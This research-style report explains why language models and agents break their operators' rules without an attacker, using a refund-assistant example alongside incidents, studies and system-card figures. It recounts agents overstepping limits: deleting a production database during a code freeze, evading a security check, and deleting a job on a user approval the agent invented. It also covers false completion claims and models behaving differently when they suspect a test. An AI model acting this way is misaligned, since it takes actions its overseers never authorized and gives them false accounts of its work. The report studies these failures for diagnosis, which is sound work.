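# How language models break their own rules when nobody is attacking them

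## What counts as breaking a rule without an attacker

A non-adversarial violation is an output or action by a large language model that breaks a rule someone gave it, when nobody was trying to make it do so. Companies use these models to answer customers, edit files, write code and spend money, and they control them largely through rules written in ordinary language, such as "do not delete anything" or "ask before you send the email". The models follow these rules most of the time.

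In a well-known case from July 2025, a company founder explicitly told a coding agent from the firm Replit not to make any changes. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. The agent deleted the company's production database, then reported that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze", as Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026).

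### How a rule reaches a model

A model handles text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's own model. In pretraining, the initial stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of a document from the words before it, and later training makes it better at following instructions. In use it repeats one step. It takes all the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. If c is the text the model starts from and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of its answer, the probability of the whole answer is

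P(y₁ … yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Anthropic warns that the same input can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

A written rule enters this process only as part of c. The developer usually puts it in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. The user's messages, the model's replies and the tools' results come after it, and all of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The harness is ordinary software around the model that passes it messages and manages the history. The model can only write a request in a set format, such as the name of a tool and an amount, and the harness runs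 the tool and pastes the result back into the text.

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that can call a refund tool, and its system prompt includes the sentence "Never approve a refund above $100 without a manager's approval." A customer wants $140 back for a broken lamp. Without that sentence, the model might give a probability of 0.9 to the tokens that approve the refund. With it, the probability might be 0.01, and most of the rest might go to a reply that offers to ask a manager. These numbers are invented, but a written rule does work by moving probability from one continuation to another, and no mechanism compares 140 with 100.

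The shop could have put the limit in the refund tool instead. One line of code would return an error whenever the amount is over $100 and the shop's records show no manager's approval, regardless of what the model had written. The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the same distinction between instructions and code. Users can keep standing instructions in a project file, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls the contents "context, not enforced configuration" and says that strict compliance isn't guaranteed. To block an action regardless of the model's output, a user needs a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before each tool call. Some hooks consult a model themselves, so their results are uncertain too. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for anything that absolutely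 must not happen, because a model can fail to follow it under pressure, in a long session or in an ambiguous situation.

Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. That seems right as a warning to developers, but as an account of what happens inside the model, it assumes that the rule still has some influence on the output. Under several of the explanations below, the rule has no such influence.

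### Attacks, refusals and plain inability

Much of the research on rule-breaking concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's training. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Attacks are not always easy to distinguish from ordinary conversation. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. They looked for cases where a harmless request led the agent to break the skill's own safety rules. They still count a user as harmless if the user makes claims that nobody can check, such as that the matter is urgent or that a third party has approved it. These claims are about the user's circumstances, while a prompt injection targets the instructions themselves.

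A customer who writes that a manager agreed to the refund yesterday is not an attacker if they believe it, even if they misheard. A customer who knows the claim is false is trying to get the rule broken and falls outside the definition, though the two messages could be identical. The difference hardly matters to the shop. Li and colleagues argue that a rule is broken by design if it holds only when the agent can verify such claims, whether or not anyone ever lies.

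The definition also doesn't specify who or what must be at fault. In one example, a user asks an agent to unlock the front door. The skill requires the agent to confirm first, but the door opens at once, partly because the script's confirmation prompt fails silently when no person is at the keyboard. This counts as a violation because the rule was broken without an attacker, even if the flaw lay in the script and a better model would not have prevented it.

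Two other things look like rule-breaking from the customer's side, and the first is a justified refusal. Developers and users both give a model instructions, which can conflict with each other or with the rules of the company that trained it. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, wants its models to follow a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this chain as the company's published rules for model behavior together with the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An assistant that turns down the $140 refund is disobeying the customer but obeying the shop. If the shop told it to lie about customers' legal rights and it declined, it would be disobeying the shop, but that wouldn't be a violation either as long as a rule higher in the chain called for the refusal.

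The other is inability. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) left pure capability limits, such as failing to solve a coding problem, out of its catalog of agent failures, and it counted misconduct even where the task succeeded. The same test works here. If the assistant cannot find the order and gives up, it has done its job badly but kept the refund rule. If it finds the order and pays out $140 on its own authority, it has broken the rule, even if the customer is satisfied. The test is harder to apply when the rule itself demands a skill the model lacks, such as replying in exactly fifty words, because failing at the skill also breaks the rule.

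### Kinds of rule

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) separates rules that make a model produce something from rules that make it hold something back. "End every response with [AUDIT-OK]" is a requirement. "Never use bullet points" is a prohibition, and it works against something the model tends to do anyway. Requirements are easier to check because each time the model meets one, it leaves a mark in the output, so a supervisor can quickly see that the model is still following the rule. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such mark, so the first sign of trouble is often a violation. Many real rules mix both types. The refund rule forbids an action and names a step that lifts the ban, but the shop could have written it as a requirement to get a manager's approval before any refund above $100.

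Instructions also differ in how long they apply. "Refund order 1182" is a one-off request that no longer applies once the assistant has dealt with it. A standing rule has to hold for the rest of the session, including in situations its author did not foresee, and later text can compete with it for influence over the assistant. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) calls such rules side constraints and sorts them into five types. The refund limit is an action constraint. The shop might add an information constraint (do not quote internal stock figures), a process constraint (check the order number before answering), a preference constraint (if two couriers would do, choose the cheaper) and an output constraint (keep replies under eighty words). Researchers tend to test rules about format, because a program can check the length of a reply, and then extrapolate to rules about money.

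### Five explanations

The refund rule could fail in at least five ways.

- The assistant writes that a manager has approved the refund, when no manager has, and pays out on the strength of its own sentence.
- Earlier in the chat it let a $120 refund through, and it now treats the $140 one the same way.
- The chat has grown long, the harness has replaced its older part with a summary, and the summary leaves the refund rule out.
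- The customer accepts store credit, and the assistant takes "refund" to mean cash.
- Nothing in particular goes wrong, but approval had a probability of 0.01 and this time the software drew it.

Each of these has become a general explanation of why models break rules, but they lead to different predictions. The best way to tell them apart is to save the full text the model received, change one thing, and rerun the model many times.

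| Explanation | What the record should show | What should happen when one thing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The assistant cites an approval that appears nowhere in its input | Violations drop once the input states that no approval is on file |
| Earlier turns | The rule is still in the input, together with a lenient precedent | Violations drop when the lenient turn goes and the rest stays |
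| Lost rule | The rule is missing from the text the model received | Violations drop when the rule goes back in |
| Unclear wording | Store credit above $100 goes through repeatedly, while cash refunds do not | Violations drop when the rule mentions store credit |
| Chance | The same input leads to compliance in most runs and a violation in a few | Edits and temperature shift the rate, but none brings it reliably to zero |

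More than one of these explanations can be true. A summary may keep "$100 refund limit" but drop the part about the manager, which loses half the rule and makes the rest unclear. An approval the model invents early in a chat becomes a precedent later. Someone who holds that models only ever follow a rule with some probability can accept all the other experiments and add that each edit made the violation rarer but none made it impossible. The remaining disagreement is about how often models would still break rules once the identifiable causes were removed. In its advice to users, Anthropic draws on several of the explanations. Besides pressure, length and ambiguity, it mentions that a model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as the context window fills (Anthropic's *Best practices*) and that it may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules.

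A single incident is seldom enough to establish that an agent broke a rule, because the public usually learns of only one run and sees the agent's confession but not the full input. In a 2026 case that Wang and colleagues include, a coding agent deleted a firm's production database and its backups in about nine seconds and afterwards wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". The confession is generated text that shows the agent could restate its rules when asked about them, but it is weak evidence that the rules were influencing the agent during the deletion. Reasons given at the time are stronger evidence. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes agents that bypass purchasing rules to complete a task and openly rationalize it, which makes it less likely that they had lost track of the rule.

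### What the reports can and cannot count

Two studies from late 2026 give some sense of scale. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or AI agents. They listed 23 kinds of failure in seven groups and had a language model sort the posts. The model found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. Instruction violation, in which the agent ignored an explicit requirement about how to do the work, accounted for 863 instances (13.0%). The only more common complaint was agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%). Departing from an agreed plan (11.5%), doing work outside the task (7.5%), and taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%) can also count as breaking a rule, depending on what the user had said.

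Wang and colleagues started from two public repositories of AI incidents, which hold mostly cases that reached the press. They pulled 979 of the 3,754 records by searching for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag and keywords in the titles. After removing duplicates and anything that was not a real failure between a deployed agent and a person, they had 695 incidents, which they assigned to one or more of 12 failure modes. The largest, with 261 incidents, was boundary violation, where the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The Replit deletion is listed under insufficient control, which has 81 incidents. The collection is much broader than the subject of this report. It includes voice assistants and a Tesla on Autopilot, many of its cases involve no explicit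 rule, and a few involve an attacker.

The figures 13.0% and 261 out of 695 don't measure how often models break their rules. If three customers complain that the shop's assistant mishandled their refunds, the shop can't work out how often the assistant breaks the rule without also knowing how many requests above $100 it handled correctly. People post about what annoyed or surprised them, not about requests that went as they should, and they can't post about failures they didn't notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to each rate five of the 23 failures. The ranking by how commonly users had experienced each failure had practically no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Of the users who rated excessive flattery, 81% had experienced it, yet no participant named it when asked to recall a failure unprompted. The users also expected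 the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so those may well be the ones missing from the record.

Trends in such data are also hard to interpret. The group of failures that includes instruction violation fell from 31.4% of the Reddit reports to 20.7% over the eighteen months. The researchers suggest that models got better at following instructions and people then gave them longer tasks, which failed in other ways. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because complaints about something else grew.

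A controlled test can give a failure rate because the total number of requests is known. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave agents ordinary requests and checked whether they respected boundaries they could have worked out from their surroundings. On requests that did not conflict with any such boundary, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an "all-safe" rate of 96.4% for file operations but only 65.6% for communication, so one overall figure for the model would mean little. Some agents treated permission they had been given for one action as permission for another. The shop's assistant would be doing the same if it took a manager's approval of one $140 refund as approval of the next.

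## The view that the model invents the facts it acts on

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although neither its inputs nor the world supports it. When a chatbot invents a birthday, the harm is usually limited to a wrong answer. But an agent may go on to act on what it invents, as when the refund assistant pays out $140 on an approval it made up. On this view, many violations occur because the model applies its rule sensibly, but to a situation it has hallucinated.

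Much of the support for this view comes from a theory of why models make things up, which was developed without rule-breaking in mind.

### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that has only been pretrained will write some falsehoods even if every document it learned from was true. Their argument is that writing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that reliably writes valid statements must give them higher probabilities than invalid ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. If a model's probabilities can't separate valid from invalid statements of a certain kind, the model will also make mistakes when it writes statements of that kind.

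To put a number on this, they divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and set the model a test. Half of the test items come from the training data and are valid. The other half are random picks from E. The model counts as accepting an item if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of items the model misjudges (iiv stands for "is it valid") and err the probability that it writes an error. Then

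err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between how much of the model's output lies above the 1/|E| line and how much of the training data does.

The formula comes from adding the errors the model writes above and below a probability threshold of 1/|E|. Suppose the model accepts a fraction f of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least f. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up a share g of the training data. If the model is calibrated, the same share g of its output consists of statements with a probability of 1/|E| or less. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be errors. The total error rate is therefore at least f + g, less the two correction terms. Because errors and valid items each make up half of the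 test, f + g is twice the misjudged share.

Birthdays show how high the error rate can get. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned nothing about the person and gives every date a probability of 1/365 will reject them all, because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364. It classifies every wrong date correctly and the right date incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

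A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The formula allows for this because such a model is badly calibrated. It almost always outputs the same sentence, which is rare in the training data, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

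Models are especially prone to error on facts that follow no pattern, because they can't work them out from other facts. Many documents mention Einstein's birthday, but an ordinary person's might appear only once, in an obituary. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how much the training data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some small terms, which lowers this minimum to about 18%, with 99% certainty, for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples.

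Not all of this applies to broken rules. The result about rare facts builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia. No training set records whether a manager approved a refund this afternoon, so counting rare facts does little to explain the shop's problem.

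The general formula covers answers to a prompt, including answers that contradict it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute the errors to the model being poorly suited to the task, since DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably got it right. Mistakes about information in the prompt, which matter most for the refund rule, should therefore become rarer as models improve.

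### Why guessing survives further training

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the field mostly compares models on tests that discourage doing so. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On a pass/fail question, a model that is 30% sure of its answer can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for abstaining, so a guess is always worth making.

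Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which a model knows 60 answers for certain and has a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses, it can expect 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones.

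| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | Score if it abstains on the 40 | Expected score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail) | 0 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −180 |

(The paper itself gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula makes it 3.)

The nine benchmarks include IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether its code passes a set of tests. Pass/fail scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification either. An agent that stops to ask for a missing permission scores zero, the same as one that fails, while an agent that assumes it has permission might still pass. This is probably the most useful part of the theory for explaining violations, because it applies whenever an agent can guess at missing information, including what a user wants.

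The argument rests on a survey of benchmarks and a proof about the best strategy for a test-taker. A direct test would be to train the same model under both kinds of scoring and compare the results. Recent models sometimes behave as the argument predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on factual questions answered without access to sources. The newer model abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. These results are consistent with more guessing, though something other than the scoring could have caused it.

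### When the rule is about truth

Some rules concern truth directly, such as "cite only the supplied documents", and inventing a source is itself a violation. Kalai and colleagues open with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model with a firm but false belief about the date would presumably have repeated it, so it's more likely that the model failed to detect that it didn't know. A rule like "Answer only if you know" helps only to the extent that the model's output depends on whether it knows.

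*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is one of two older cases of invented company policy that are often cited here. An airline chatbot had told a bereaved customer they could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which excluded such claims. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The case is important in law but provides little evidence about language models, because the conversation took place in November 2022 and the ruling doesn't establish what kind of software the chatbot was.

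The case of Cursor, an AI code editor, is clearer. In April 2025, some of its users were logged out whenever they switched between computers. The company's AI support bot told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some users announced they were cancelling before a co-founder apologized. The bot broke a rule if Cursor had instructed it to state only actual policy. If Cursor had merely instructed it to be helpful, the bot gave a wrong answer without breaking a rule, and the company was at fault for not including one.

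### When an invented permission makes the act look allowed

A model that fabricates a fact can also break a rule that isn't about truthfulness. Many rules forbid an act until someone approves it, and an invented approval only appears to satisfy them.

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gareth Dwyer, describes a case from January 2026. Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and name its five worst errors. It found five bad typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In a second case, Claude Code asked whether to rerun a search for cheap flights, then answered in the user's voice, thanking itself and saying that the user would check the remaining routes by hand.

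*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) collects similar reports from other people. In one, Claude Code wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a piece of computing hardware, and then insisted that the user had given the order. In another, it asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as the user's approval to save the code changes.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same behavior in sessions where the agent was checking on training runs in a loop with nobody at the keyboard. Between checks, it wrote messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. Some of these messages told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. The behavior appeared in Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

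Two explanations for these cases put the fault in different places. Dwyer originally suspected the harness. In the text that reaches the model, special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the harness put something the model had written for itself under the user's marker, the model's input would then show the user saying "please deploy". The model would be following its input faithfully, and Dwyer would be right to call the bug categorically distinct from hallucination.

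The other explanation is that the model writes the user's turn itself. Pretraining teaches a model to continue any kind of text, including both sides of a dialogue, and the turn markers normally keep it to its own side. One commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* suggested that Claude had misread or garbled the markers and continued as if it were in the user's turn. In that case, the model is wrong about who wrote the words, and the approval is an ordinary hallucination.

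The published evidence slightly favors the second explanation. Mislabeling by the harness would not explain why the word "Human" is spelled out in the message. Another commenter posted an excerpt in which the invented approval ("Yes, please commit") has the same on-screen symbol as the agent's other output, so at least the display attributed it correctly. The approval came just after a notice that a background task had finished, while a question to the user was still unanswered. In the monitoring loops, too, software prompts the model to continue when the next message would naturally come from a person who hasn't said anything. Readers also told Dwyer about similar problems in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, which is evidence against a bug specific to Claude Code. Several of them had noticed the problem in conversations close to the limit of the context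 window.

Logs could show whether the fault lies in the model or the harness, if they included the model's raw output and the exact text the harness sent back on the next step. If the raw output contains the invented message as an imitation of a user's turn, the model produced it. If the raw output contains the same words as ordinary reasoning, and the next input shows them under the user's marker, the harness mislabeled them. Both faults could occur together. Sending the saved text to the model without the harness would show whether the invented turn comes back. Moving the sentence under the correct marker would show whether the model still treats it as the user's.

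Anthropic found a more troubling case while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. An experiment needed computing power that another job was using, and the tool for deleting jobs required the user's explicit approval. The model quoted the user as writing "Bypass limit for deletes please. Make sure we are deleting right things", but the user had never written this. This case can be explained without a mix-up of markers, because the model supplied the approval exactly where the check required it. The model had also mentioned deleting the job before the made-up approval appeared.

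The order of events makes it hard to tell whether the false premise caused the deletion or the model invented it to justify the deletion. A commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* had the same worry. If a model can hallucinate a user who says it's fine to skip a test, it can cut corners while still obeying the user. If these inventions were plain errors, models should invent refusals about as often as approvals, at least where both would fit the conversation. The known cases are mixed. The invented user in the flight search told the agent to stop, which gained the agent nothing except less work, and the invented user who wanted the typos published had no obvious use to the model. The deletion looks different, and it belongs with other cases in which models overstate what a user has authorized.

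### When the model reports compliance that did not happen

The third way fabrication leads to violations is through the model's reports of what it has done. Suppose the shop requires the assistant to check the order number before answering, and the assistant writes "I have checked your order" without having looked it up. It has broken the requirement, but its reply contains the statement a supervisor would look for as evidence of compliance. The false report also stays in the conversation, where later steps may rely on it.

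Anthropic estimates how often this happens by running an automated check on episodes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The check flags an episode if the model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. On a set of tasks the company has used since early 2026, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates for the more recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. The check flags only clear-cut contradictions, so the true rates are probably higher.

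A different measure gives very different rates. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026), an agency's reading of the June system card for the previous model, reports dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The training check had found a problem in fewer than one in 200 of Sonnet 4.6's episodes. Newer models do better on both measures, but neither gives the probability that an agent's report is false in ordinary use.

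### How well the tests measure invention

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether the model would claim to have tools it didn't have or make up the content of missing files. In a related test, the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. An agent that accepts a user's false premise is relying on something untrue, just as it would be if it had invented the premise itself.

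The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a broader audit. One model plays the users and sets up situations, and another reads the transcripts and scores them on several dozen kinds of behavior. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations on each model, drawn from some 2,100 written scenarios. One of the scored behaviors is "input hallucination", which means inventing or materially misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier user messages. Another is "false completion claims", which means saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on both, and by a significant margin on input hallucination. Although these scores are good for ranking models, they are a bad way to estimate risk, because they depend heavily on which scenarios the company chose and because the judge scores every transcript for every behavior, however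 unlikely it is to occur there.

Later models have continued the trend on the audit as a whole. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best overall scores up to then, and says the model is much less likely than recent ones to act outside its given boundaries. But models increasingly recognize tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, cheema (2026) cites an examination of the model's internal activity. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little indication of how this changed the model's behavior. If models take more care over facts when they suspect a test, the audit makes hallucination look rarer than it is in use.

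Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company. The invented approval for the deletion belongs to this category. But an agent can produce hundreds of outputs in one session, so the share of sessions affected could be much larger.

### Correct facts and broken rules

Now suppose the refund assistant gets every fact right. If asked, it would correctly state the amount, the limit, and that no manager has approved anything. It could still approve the refund. Its rule restricts what it may do, and describing the situation accurately doesn't determine how much that restriction influences the next token.

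In another case from Anthropic's monitoring, a faulty security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, which save and track changes to code. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognize it, but a separate safeguard stopped the command. The workaround depended on an accurate idea of how the check worked rather than on a false belief.

False statements don't always come from false beliefs either. Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that asks it to say something it knows is false, if the harm seems low. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity also found what the company calls "knowing fabrication". So when a transcript contains an invented fact right before a violation, the model may still have had the correct information.

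The audit results also suggest that one model can invent fewer facts than another without being better at waiting for approval. If invented facts caused most violations, a model that invents fewer of them should also break fewer rules about approval. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated its inputs significantly less than earlier models, including Opus 5, and it was also less likely to ignore explicit constraints, as the view predicts. But it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to take actions meant to wait for a person's approval, and it more readily accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

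A defender of the view could answer that the model in such cases has a different false belief, such as that the rule doesn't apply. That may sometimes be true, but if every violation counts as proof of some hidden false belief, the view no longer predicts anything.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose, scoring that penalizes confident mistakes, would discourage an assistant from asserting an approval it isn't sure about. But it wouldn't stop an assistant from paying out without asking the manager when it correctly believes, with 99% confidence, that the customer deserves the money.

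## The view that earlier turns weaken a rule still in view

When the shop's assistant lets a $120 refund through early in a chat, its approval stays in the context window alongside the refund rule, and both affect what the model writes next. On this view, a model can follow a rule at the start of a conversation and break it later because of the text added in between.

### Context poisoning

The best-known name for this problem comes from a 2025 run of the video game Pokémon Blue, played by an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A harness turned the agent's outputs into button presses. According to a description that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces, the harness summarized the agent's actions every 100 turns, kept the summaries in the context, and compressed them again every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini checked the same context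 for hallucinations and other mistakes.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes how an agent playing Pokémon became fixated on false information. In later remakes of the game, the player has to bring a thirsty guard an item called TEA, and the agent fixated on this item even though it doesn't exist in the original game. In especially bad cases of what the report calls "context poisoning", false information about the game filled the agent's goals and summaries and could take a very long time to undo. The agent repeated the same incorrect statement and adopted odd strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint. Some fixations came from the Gemini instance assigned to catch hallucinations.

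A mistake can last this long because the model keeps reading it. Suppose the agent mistakenly writes at turn 90 that the guard wants tea. The summary at turn 100 repeats the claim, the agent sets a goal of finding tea, and the next summary records that goal. By then the original sentence has left the context, but the claim remains in several other places.

*Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (Breunig, 2025) brought the term to more people who build agents, and lists poisoning as one of four ways a context can go wrong. *How to Fix Your Context* (Willison, 2025) quotes Breunig's definitions. Poisoning happens when an error enters the context and the model repeatedly refers to it. Distraction happens when the context is so long that the model neglects what it learned in training, confusion when irrelevant information lowers the quality of the answer, and clash when new information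 conflicts with the rest of the prompt.

By these definitions, the $120 refund is closer to a clash, because it isn't a false statement. Context poisoning applies to rules in a looser sense, which also covers a bad precedent that the model keeps reading. The Pokémon case shows how an error persists, but it is weak evidence about rules, because the agent was wrong about the game rather than disobedient, and the report describes no test in which someone removed the false text and replayed the same situation.

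### Attention to the rule

One possible mechanism is that a rule loses influence as the text around it grows. The models in this report are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the network gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from it. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the text means less on another. If the system prompt takes up the first s of t tokens, its share of the attention is

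π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)

where α(t,i) is the weight on token i. If the network spread its attention evenly, the share would simply be s/t. A system prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000.

Li, Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test the chatbot at a given round, they replaced the last message with a fixed question and used a program to score the answer. Across 200 of these conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's. The researchers call this instruction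 drift and also found it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

They then measured attention to the system prompt. It stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Evenly spread attention would instead decline smoothly. Their explanation is that a model's own text stays within a narrow region of its internal representations, while text from someone else can fall outside it and compete more with the system prompt.

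As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. The evidence for a link is weaker still because the attention plot comes from a single component of a much smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. Li and colleagues also built a method that raises attention to the system prompt, and it gave a better trade-off between stability and general performance than two alternatives, one of which was repeating the prompt. This is some evidence that falling attention causes drift, but raising attention to a rule might improve compliance even if something else had caused the drift.

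Later models also have trouble with long inputs. *Context Rot*, a report from Chroma, which sells search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. They became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. This fits the idea that length matters, but it doesn't show that declining attention to a particular rule is the cause.

### The model's own replies as examples

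A second mechanism depends on what the earlier text contains. If a prompt includes a few examples of a task, a model will usually follow their pattern without further training. Its own past replies look like such examples. Once the assistant has approved one refund above $100, the chat contains an example of doing so.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect in tasks with many steps, which it calls self-conditioning. A model that can see its own past errors becomes more likely to make new ones. In one experiment, the researchers let Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it could work accurately. Removing the older turns worked because each step of the task depended only on the state just before it. An agent that has to remember an instruction from the start of the session can't discard all of its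 earlier history.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect. Prompting it to check its earlier work did not fully remove the effect, and reasoning models given that prompt overthought the problem and used up their context faster.

The two mechanisms predict different things about a long conversation in which the model has kept the rule so far. If attention is the problem, the rule should still weaken, because more text competes with it. If the model's own replies are the problem, earlier replies that followed the rule should help the model keep following it, and most of the harm should come after the first violation.

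### Assumptions made too early

A third mechanism is that the model commits itself before it has all the facts. A customer asks whether they can return a lamp, and the assistant promises a full refund. Two messages later, the customer mentions that the lamp cost $140. To follow the refund rule, the assistant must now break its promise.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task piece by piece. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that together contain the same information. In one math problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The model learns only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. The other tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls,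 table captions and document summaries. A language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

The researchers ran 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each of three conditions. This came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The model received either the original instruction (Full), all the shards as a list in one message (Concat), or one shard at a time (Sharded). From the ten scores on an instruction, each between 0 and 100, they calculated an average and two further measures:

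- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

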